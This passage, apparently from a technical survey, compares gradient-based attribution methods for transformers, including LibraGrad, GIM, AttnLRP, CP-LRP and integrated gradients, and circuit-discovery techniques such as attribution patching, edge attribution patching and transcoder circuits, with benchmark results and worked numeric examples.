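LibraGrad improved every gradient method on average, but it barely improved gradient times input and made it worse on a set of medical X-rays. The large gain came when the scores also included the hidden layers. With uncorrected gradients, GenAtt beat both AttnLRP (40.6) and CP-LRP (33.9). This suggests that gradient times input does poorly in vision transformers partly because it uses the gradient only at the input.

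LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues introduced for vision transformers in 2024, builds on the same idea. It takes the true gradient of the class score with respect to each layer's attention weights, discards the negative values, and combines the rest across heads and layers. It uses no special backward rule for any type of layer.

The two deletion studies rank AttnLRP and gradient-weighted attention in opposite orders on ImageNet photographs. The studies used different measures and may also have used different settings. Achtibat and colleagues warn that adjusting γ "remains crucial" in vision transformers, and in their test, CP-LRP without the γ rule was no better than gradient-weighted attention.

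Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took four explanation procedures, including SmoothGrad, and changed only the backward pass, treating gates, normalization statistics and attention weights as constants. They made 20 comparisons on the Pyramid Vision Transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images and five measures. The modified pass was better in 13 and worse in five, and two were inconclusive. It was better in every comparison on localization and on infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input. Results on correlation-based measures of faithfulness were mixed.

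### Redundant information in attention

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) identified another reason that gradients can be misleading in attention. Suppose the attention weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1. Removing the first token's attention score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens if the second score is removed instead. Only removing both changes the output, so the gradient for each score is about zero even though the two together determine the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it often in real language models.

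GIM (gradient interaction modifications) treats the divisor in normalization as a constant, halves the gradient for each factor of a product, and changes the softmax used in the backward pass. It recomputes that softmax at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by a number greater than 1 before applying it. For attention scores of (5, 5, 0), dividing by 2 raises the third weight from 0.003 to 0.039, which moves the gradients for the first two scores away from zero.

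They compared methods on seven language models and six datasets. The table gives their results for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The measure is comprehensiveness, the average fall in the output as they replace the highest-scored tokens with spaces, so higher is better.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
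| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| CP-LRP | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | not tested | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GIM or AttnLRP did best on the Llama and Qwen models. Integrated gradients did best on Gemma-2 2B, even though Edin and colleagues had chosen GIM's temperature using that model on FEVER and one other dataset. On a second measure, which replaces the lowest-scored tokens first and rewards a small change in the output, GIM narrowly beat integrated gradients on Gemma-2 2B.

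CP-LRP did worse than plain gradient times input on two of these four models. Edin and colleagues describe it as changing only normalization and attention, so double counting would remain in the gated layers, which all four models have. This may partly explain the worse results.

### Tests with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided deletion by choosing a task in which people know which word matters. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". They collected about 29,000 natural sentences and explained the difference between a model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. A method succeeds if the subject is among its two highest-scored tokens.

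| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |

ALTI-Logit splits the output into contributions from each layer and traces the attention contributions, but not the MLP contributions, back to the tokens.

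The best method depends on the model. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it came behind both ALTI-Logit and the version of LRP with constant attention weights. The larger GPT-2 and Llama models showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. The size of the true gradient tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base, but the gradient's size was barely better than chance on Llama. Gradient times input did poorly on all three models.

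Benchmark scores also depend on the labels. An earlier benchmark of this kind labeled the first subject in a sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to another subject. After Arras and colleagues corrected the labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the subject's rank.

Comparing the scores with a known answer tests whether they match what a person would point to. It tests faithfulness only if the model relies on the same word, and a language model could also tell from other nearby words whether the subject is singular or plural. The same limitation applies to the question-answering test that Achtibat and colleagues ran on Mixtral 8x7b, where the answer was a known passage in the text. The top-scored token was in that passage for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat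 and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Mixtral to its additional nonlinear layers, including the softmax that sends each token to different parts of the network.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how much a test against a known answer and a deletion test can disagree. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the output to the input. The true gradient and the αβ rule each correspond to an equilibrium of such a game, and changing how the players choose routes gives new attribution methods. The study tested these methods on ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs with known object outlines.

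| Method | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| New game-based method | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The new method put the most relevance on the object, while AttnLRP best predicted the effects of deletion. Even when the researchers chose the game's settings for faithfulness, the new method's deletion score improved only to 6.78. A network can use the background of a photograph, so a method that keeps its scores inside the object's outline may leave out something that affected the output. Both LRP variants beat the true gradient on both measures.

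### Changing the order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that AttnLRP's rule for products isn't implementation invariant. Take y = x1 · x2 · x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

| How the network computes y | AttnLRP's scores |
|---|---|
| (x1 · x2) · x3 | (6, 6, 12) |
| x1 · (x2 · x3) | (12, 6, 6) |
| All three at once | (8, 8, 8) |

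In the first network, x3 receives half of the 24, and x1 and x2 share the other half. In the second, x1 receives half, and x2 and x3 share the rest. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (8, 8, 8) regardless of how the network groups the factors.

Treating one factor as a constant also makes the scores depend on how the product is written. If the left factor is always the constant, x3 receives all 24 under both groupings, but reversing the order of the factors gives all 24 to x1.

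To test this on a trained network, You and colleagues built a small digit classifier with simplified attention that has no softmax. Without the softmax, the network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output. The correlation between AttnLRP's scores for the two orders was 0.79, while for integrated gradients it was 1. In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, which fixes their order. The proof shows that the rule depends on the implementation, but the size of the effect in ordinary transformers is unknown.

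You et al. also measured how well each method matches leave-one-out effects, the changes in the output when each token is left out in turn. They used BERT-base on two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). The deletion gap in the table is the difference between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | The same, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
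|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The simpler CP-LRP matched leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP on SST and about as well on IMDB. You et al. then switched AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment of attention one layer at a time, and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current attention scores. When several large scores are about equal, that slope can fail to reflect the effect of removing one of them entirely.

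Implementation invariance rules out one kind of error, but it doesn't make the scores faithful. Integrated gradients is implementation invariant, yet its correlation with leave-one-out was about zero on both datasets. In the digit classifier its correlation was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was close to zero.

Leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either. When two tokens contain the same information, removing either one may change nothing, as in GIM's example of self-repair. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers fire fatal shots at once. Both are responsible, even though the victim would still have died if only one had fired. A method that credits both tokens will disagree with leave-one-out, but for many purposes it will give the better explanation.

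### Which changes to the gradient are worth making

The case is strongest for treating the divisor in normalization as a constant. Without this change, the scores lose nearly the whole output at each normalization step, and CP-LRP, AttnLRP, LibraGrad and GIM all include it. It isn't enough by itself, though. When Edin and colleagues added their changes to gradient times input separately and in combination, the constant divisor and the halving of products improved faithfulness much more together than either did alone, and the combination gave substantial gains on all seven models.

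Correcting the double counting of products is therefore also worthwhile, but an even split isn't clearly the best correction for attention. AttnLRP's split did better on Llama and Mixtral, while constant attention weights did better on GPT-2 and on BERT's leave-one-out effects. In *Playing the Network Backward*, replacing the constant attention weights with the full gradient lowered the relevance on the object from 0.711 to 0.624. But explaining why a model attended to a token requires a rule that passes relevance to the queries and keys, and constant attention weights pass them none.

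The γ rule is worth using in vision transformers if deletion tests are the measure of faithfulness and γ is tuned. The higher softmax temperature is harder to recommend in general. It helped most of the models in GIM's tests but sometimes made the scores for Qwen-2.5 1.5B less faithful. That model's gradients were about a hundred times as large as the others', but Edin and colleagues couldn't show that this was the cause. They also say they can't be sure that the gains on other models came from correcting self-repair, since the temperature changes the gradient in other ways.

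The benefit of these changes may be smaller in practical use than in attribution tests. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) chose neurons to adjust so that a language model would perform a task without examples. They compared choosing neurons by the true gradient and by one modified with the LRP rules for normalization, products and activation functions. Across three models, two types of task and two numbers of neurons, the modified gradient gave higher accuracy in seven of 12 cases and lower accuracy in five. Average accuracy was 72% with the true gradient and 76% with the modified one. Refining the chosen set step by step helped much more, bringing accuracy to between 86% and 99%.

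## Scoring a network's internal parts and the links between them

An attribution can explain a hidden unit instead of the output. In the running example, a backward pass from h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) returns the gradient (1, −1). Gradient times input gives (2, −1), which sums to h1's value of 1. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *ADAG* to find which parts of a text activate neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested 128 random neurons in each layer. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

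A backward pass starts from a single number, so each new target needs a new pass. When the target is the output, one pass gives the output's derivative with respect to every hidden unit. Researchers use these derivatives to search for circuits, the small sets of units and links that produce a particular behavior.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching directly measures a hidden unit's effect. For example, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a second prompt with the names swapped, records the unit's value, and inserts that value into the original run. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, the unit contributed to that preference. This kind of sentence completion, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test case for circuits.

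Testing each unit requires a separate run, which is too slow for large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron values to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. For a unit n and output y, the score is

(n on the original prompt − n on the second prompt) · ∂y/∂n

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. The derivative is the slope of y at the unit's current value, and the difference is the size of the step that patching would take. Their product is a straight-line estimate of how far y would fall. (Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) If the unit's value is a list of numbers, as it is for an attention head, the products are added up.

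Two forward passes compute the values and one backward pass computes the derivatives, regardless of the number of units. The formula is gradient times input applied to hidden units, with the second prompt as the baseline. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the formula takes one line of PyTorch code.

The estimate is poor when the slope changes a lot between the two values. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens attention scores of 10 and 0, so the first token's weight is 0.99995. If patching a key lowers the first score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, but the slope at the original scores predicts a fall of only 0.0005.

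Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Like DeepLIFT, the correction replaces the slope at a point with the actual change across one layer. In their example on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, it accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching.

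They recommend attribution patching as a filter, followed by activation patching on the highest-scoring units. The second step catches scores that are too high, but it misses important units with scores close to zero because those units are never tested.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read. A unit can therefore affect the output directly or by changing the units in between. Attribution patching sums the effects along all these routes.

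A graph with three units shows what this hides. Let a be a hidden unit, and let

b = ReLU(2·a)

c = 3·a − b

where c is the output. On the original prompt a is 2, so b is 4 and c is 2. On the second prompt all three are 0.

In the backward pass, the derivative is −1 for b and 3 − 2 = 1 for a, so b scores −4 and a scores 2. The score for a is correct, since replacing a with 0 lowers c from 2 to 0. But this score is the sum of 6 from the direct link and −4 through b. If the network were c = a, the score would also be 2, so it doesn't show whether b carried any of the effect.

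To isolate the direct effect, we treat b as a constant with a stop-gradient. The derivative for a becomes 3 and its score becomes 6. The original score minus this one is −4, which is the effect through b.

Adding the routes together can also hide an important unit. If the middle unit is changed to b = ReLU(3·a − 3), b and c are both 3 on the original prompt and both 0 on the second. The derivative of c with respect to a is 3 − 3 = 0, so a scores zero, even though replacing it would lower c from 3 to 0. The effect through b is really −3, but the slope gives −6, which exactly cancels the direct effect of 6.

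To find such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute scores. They then divided the direct effect by the total effect for three units that this method had recovered. The ratio is 2 in the example above. It was 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the recovered units, compared with a median of 0.77 among units with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third unit had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

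### Scores for links

If the final output is the only target, separating the links doesn't require extra passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the sending unit by the output's derivative along one link. In the original three-unit graph, this gives:

| Link | Change in the sending unit | Derivative of c along the link | Score |
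|---|---|---|---|
| a to c | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| a to b | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| b to c | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The two links that leave unit a have scores of 6 and −4, which add up to the unit's score of 2. An ordinary backward pass computes the derivative along each link before adding the derivatives up, so a program only has to keep them separate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says that scoring any number of links takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models in this research, has around 10,000 links between its attention heads and MLPs, and patching them individually would take one run per link.

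The gradient at a single point can be near zero even for a link that matters, so one variant averages the gradient along a line between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

These scores measure each link's effect on the final output, not on the unit the link feeds into. In the example, a supplies all of b's value of 4, but the link from a to b scores −4 because b lowers c. If b fed several later units, the score would combine b's effects on the output through all of them.

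To score a link by its effect on the receiving unit, the backward pass has to start there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The link score is

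(derivative of the target with respect to the source) · (value of the source) · (importance of the source)

with stop-gradients on every subcomponent except the source. Importance runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the model needs the source on this input. In the three-unit graph, with an importance of 1 for each unit, a scores 4 for the target b. For the target c, a scores 6 and b scores −4. Each target's scores add up to its value.

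Bushnaq and colleagues used these scores to study the prompt "The princess lost", for which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The strongest positive link to the output came from a subcomponent in the last attention layer, and removing it changed the top prediction to "his". The links into this subcomponent led back to "princess". Another route started at the verb "lost" and raised the probability of a pronoun.

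The six subcomponents on these two routes were enough to produce "her" with a probability of 0.895, but they don't fully explain the prediction. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to leave the other subcomponents partly active, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same kind of test, a graph with 150 subcomponents produced "her" with a probability of 0.443. The strongest links can show how a piece of information traveled and still leave out most of what the prediction depends on.

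### Following links back through the network

Some methods build a circuit recursively: they find what contributed most to the target, then what contributed most to those units, and so on.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, first replace each MLP with a transcoder. This is a wider network trained to imitate the MLP while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector that it reads with and a decoder vector that it writes with. The score for a link between two features is

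(value of the earlier feature) · (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

If the earlier feature has the value 2, its decoder is (1, 3), and the later feature's encoder is (2, 1), then the dot product is 5 and the score is 2 × 5 = 10. The algorithm scores all the earlier features for one target, keeps the strongest, and makes each of them a target in turn. Every target needs a new round of dot products, but not another run of the model.

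The dot product of 5 depends only on the weights, so it describes the link on every input, while a gradient through the original MLP describes it only on the current input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret a feature without looking at any example text. They multiplied its encoder vector by the vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of surnames. But the method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. It also describes the transcoders, which only approximate the original MLPs.

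*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced hierarchical attribution, which builds the whole circuit in one backward pass. At each unit, the method multiplies the unit's value by its derivative. If the result is below a threshold, the method removes the unit and blocks the gradient there, so earlier units get no credit or blame for routes through it.

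In the three-unit graph with a threshold of 1, the pass reaches b first and blocks it because its score is −4, so a then scores 6. Pruning after an ordinary backward pass would also remove b, but would leave a with a score of 2. The correct score in the pruned graph is 6, because c is then just 3·a.

It also shows a weakness of the method. The pruned graph's output is three times the original output of 2 because pruning removed the unit that lowered the output.

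Ge and colleagues compared the two ways of pruning on 20 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, at 30 levels of pruning. Pruning during the pass consistently preserved more of the model's score for the right answer. They read the preserved amount directly from the attribution scores, using a theorem that the inputs' scores sum to the target's value in the pruned graph, so the test doesn't show how the real model would behave without the pruned parts.

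| Method | What it scores | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Each unit's effect on the output | One forward pass per unit |
| Attribution patching | An estimate of the same effect | Two forward passes and one backward pass in all |
| Edge attribution patching | Each link's effect on the output | The same |
| Hierarchical attribution | Units that remain after pruning | One forward and one backward pass in all |
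| Transcoder circuits | Direct effect on each chosen feature | One round of dot products per target |
| Subcomponent links | Direct effect on each chosen subcomponent | One backward pass per target |

### Do local rules improve the scores?

Relevance patching uses the same formula as attribution patching and takes the same amount of compute, but replaces the true derivative with the modified one from LRP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The output was the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

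Across these models, relevance patching agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did, with the largest gains for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The true gradient was useless in that case, and changing the backward rules fixed the problem without extra computation.

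All the prompts came from a few sentence templates, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, this time including integrated gradients. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. This suggests that the modified rules can do the same job as averaging many true gradients.

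*Matryoshka attribution* compares methods more broadly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts running normally and replaces the others' values with those from a second prompt. It measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the parts, and combines the results into one number, which is about 0.25 for random scores.

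*Matryoshka attribution* introduces a method that learns its scores through training. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the lower-scoring parts, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. The method came first on the official leaderboard for links, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In separate tests, it beat integrated gradients, AttnLRP and GIM for both units and links.

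The learned method has no special rules for attention, normalization or any other layer. Its updates come from true gradients, and under simple training conditions the first update equals, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. However, the method trains on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures, which gives it an advantage over methods with a fixed formula. It also produces one set of scores for a whole task, so it doesn't explain individual prompts.

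On a second measure, which rewards very small circuits that still give the right answer, the learned method did better or slightly worse than integrated gradients, depending on which parts were scored.

The rankings show that the true gradient fails on MLPs. The learned scores agreed with the weaker gradient methods about attention heads but not about MLPs. They agreed about both with AttnLRP and with expected gradients, which averages true gradients over many points. These results match the large gain for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large and support the idea that either local rules or averaging can correct the gradient.

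Dual Path Attribution also uses local rules. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe it under a new name in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The method starts from the vector the model uses to score the target word and passes it backward through the network once, without a second prompt. By default, each attention head sends half the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and gated layers split it evenly. These rules closely resemble AttnLRP's, but the paper's comparison did not include AttnLRP.

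Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then removed the highest-ranked parts or kept only those. The table shows how much of the target word's probability remained with only the top parts, minus how much remained without them. Known 1000 is a set of factual statements to complete.

| Ranking method | Known 1000 | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
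| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Most active attention heads | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Values above 100 are possible because removing parts that oppose the answer can raise its probability. Dual Path Attribution was far ahead on factual statements but only slightly better than attribution patching on IOI. Simply ranking attention heads by how active they were did better than attribution patching on both tasks, and better than Dual Path Attribution on IOI. I would therefore not draw strong conclusions from small differences on this test.

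Dual Path Attribution reportedly took 129 seconds on a set of reading-comprehension questions, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. Attribution patching also needs only a fixed number of passes, so this speed advantage isn't a reason to choose Dual Path Attribution over it.

The best rule also depended on what was being scored. For input tokens, results were best when 50–70% of the signal went through the values and the matching path in gated layers. For internal parts, the best share was about 20%. A rule tuned on input attributions may therefore be a poor choice for finding circuits.

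### When following links is worth the cost

Following links only adds computation when the goal is to measure each unit's total effect on the output. Dunefsky and colleagues note that their recursion computes gradient times input, so adding up every route gives the same number as a single gradient call on the transcoder model with attention and normalization held fixed. Keeping only the strongest routes makes the total less accurate, because many weak routes can add up to a large effect.

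Link scores are needed to show how units work together. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes the angle bracket after "< u , v", which it does with a probability of 0.547. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs at the final position lowered the probability to 0.015, and removing the layer 2 attention outputs there lowered it to 0.02. Both layers clearly matter, but these numbers don't show whether they work in parallel or one feeds the other. The link scores show that they work at least partly in sequence. Layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to the current position, where it helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening bracket.

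Links can also show which input of a unit carried an effect. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) pass credit backward from any chosen unit without using gradients, and follow the queries, keys and values separately. They compared the results with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small using path patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching as changing a value along one route while leaving the rest of the network alone.

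In this circuit, some heads copy a name to the output, and others steer them away from the repeated name by changing their queries. Across 100 prompts, the steering heads appeared among the contributors to those queries every time, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the contributors to the keys 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

Relevance patching would miss this link because its usual rule treats attention weights as constants and gives queries no relevance. The rule can bring scores closer overall to those from activation patching and still miss the link a researcher is looking for.

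However, a large contribution does not always show that a unit has a role in the task. Chen and colleagues reran the calculation on control prompts without the repeated name. Known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while units in the lowest layer appeared almost as often as they had on the original prompts. Those units contribute to nearly every prediction, much as a bias does, so they would have looked like part of the circuit if only a single prompt had been examined.
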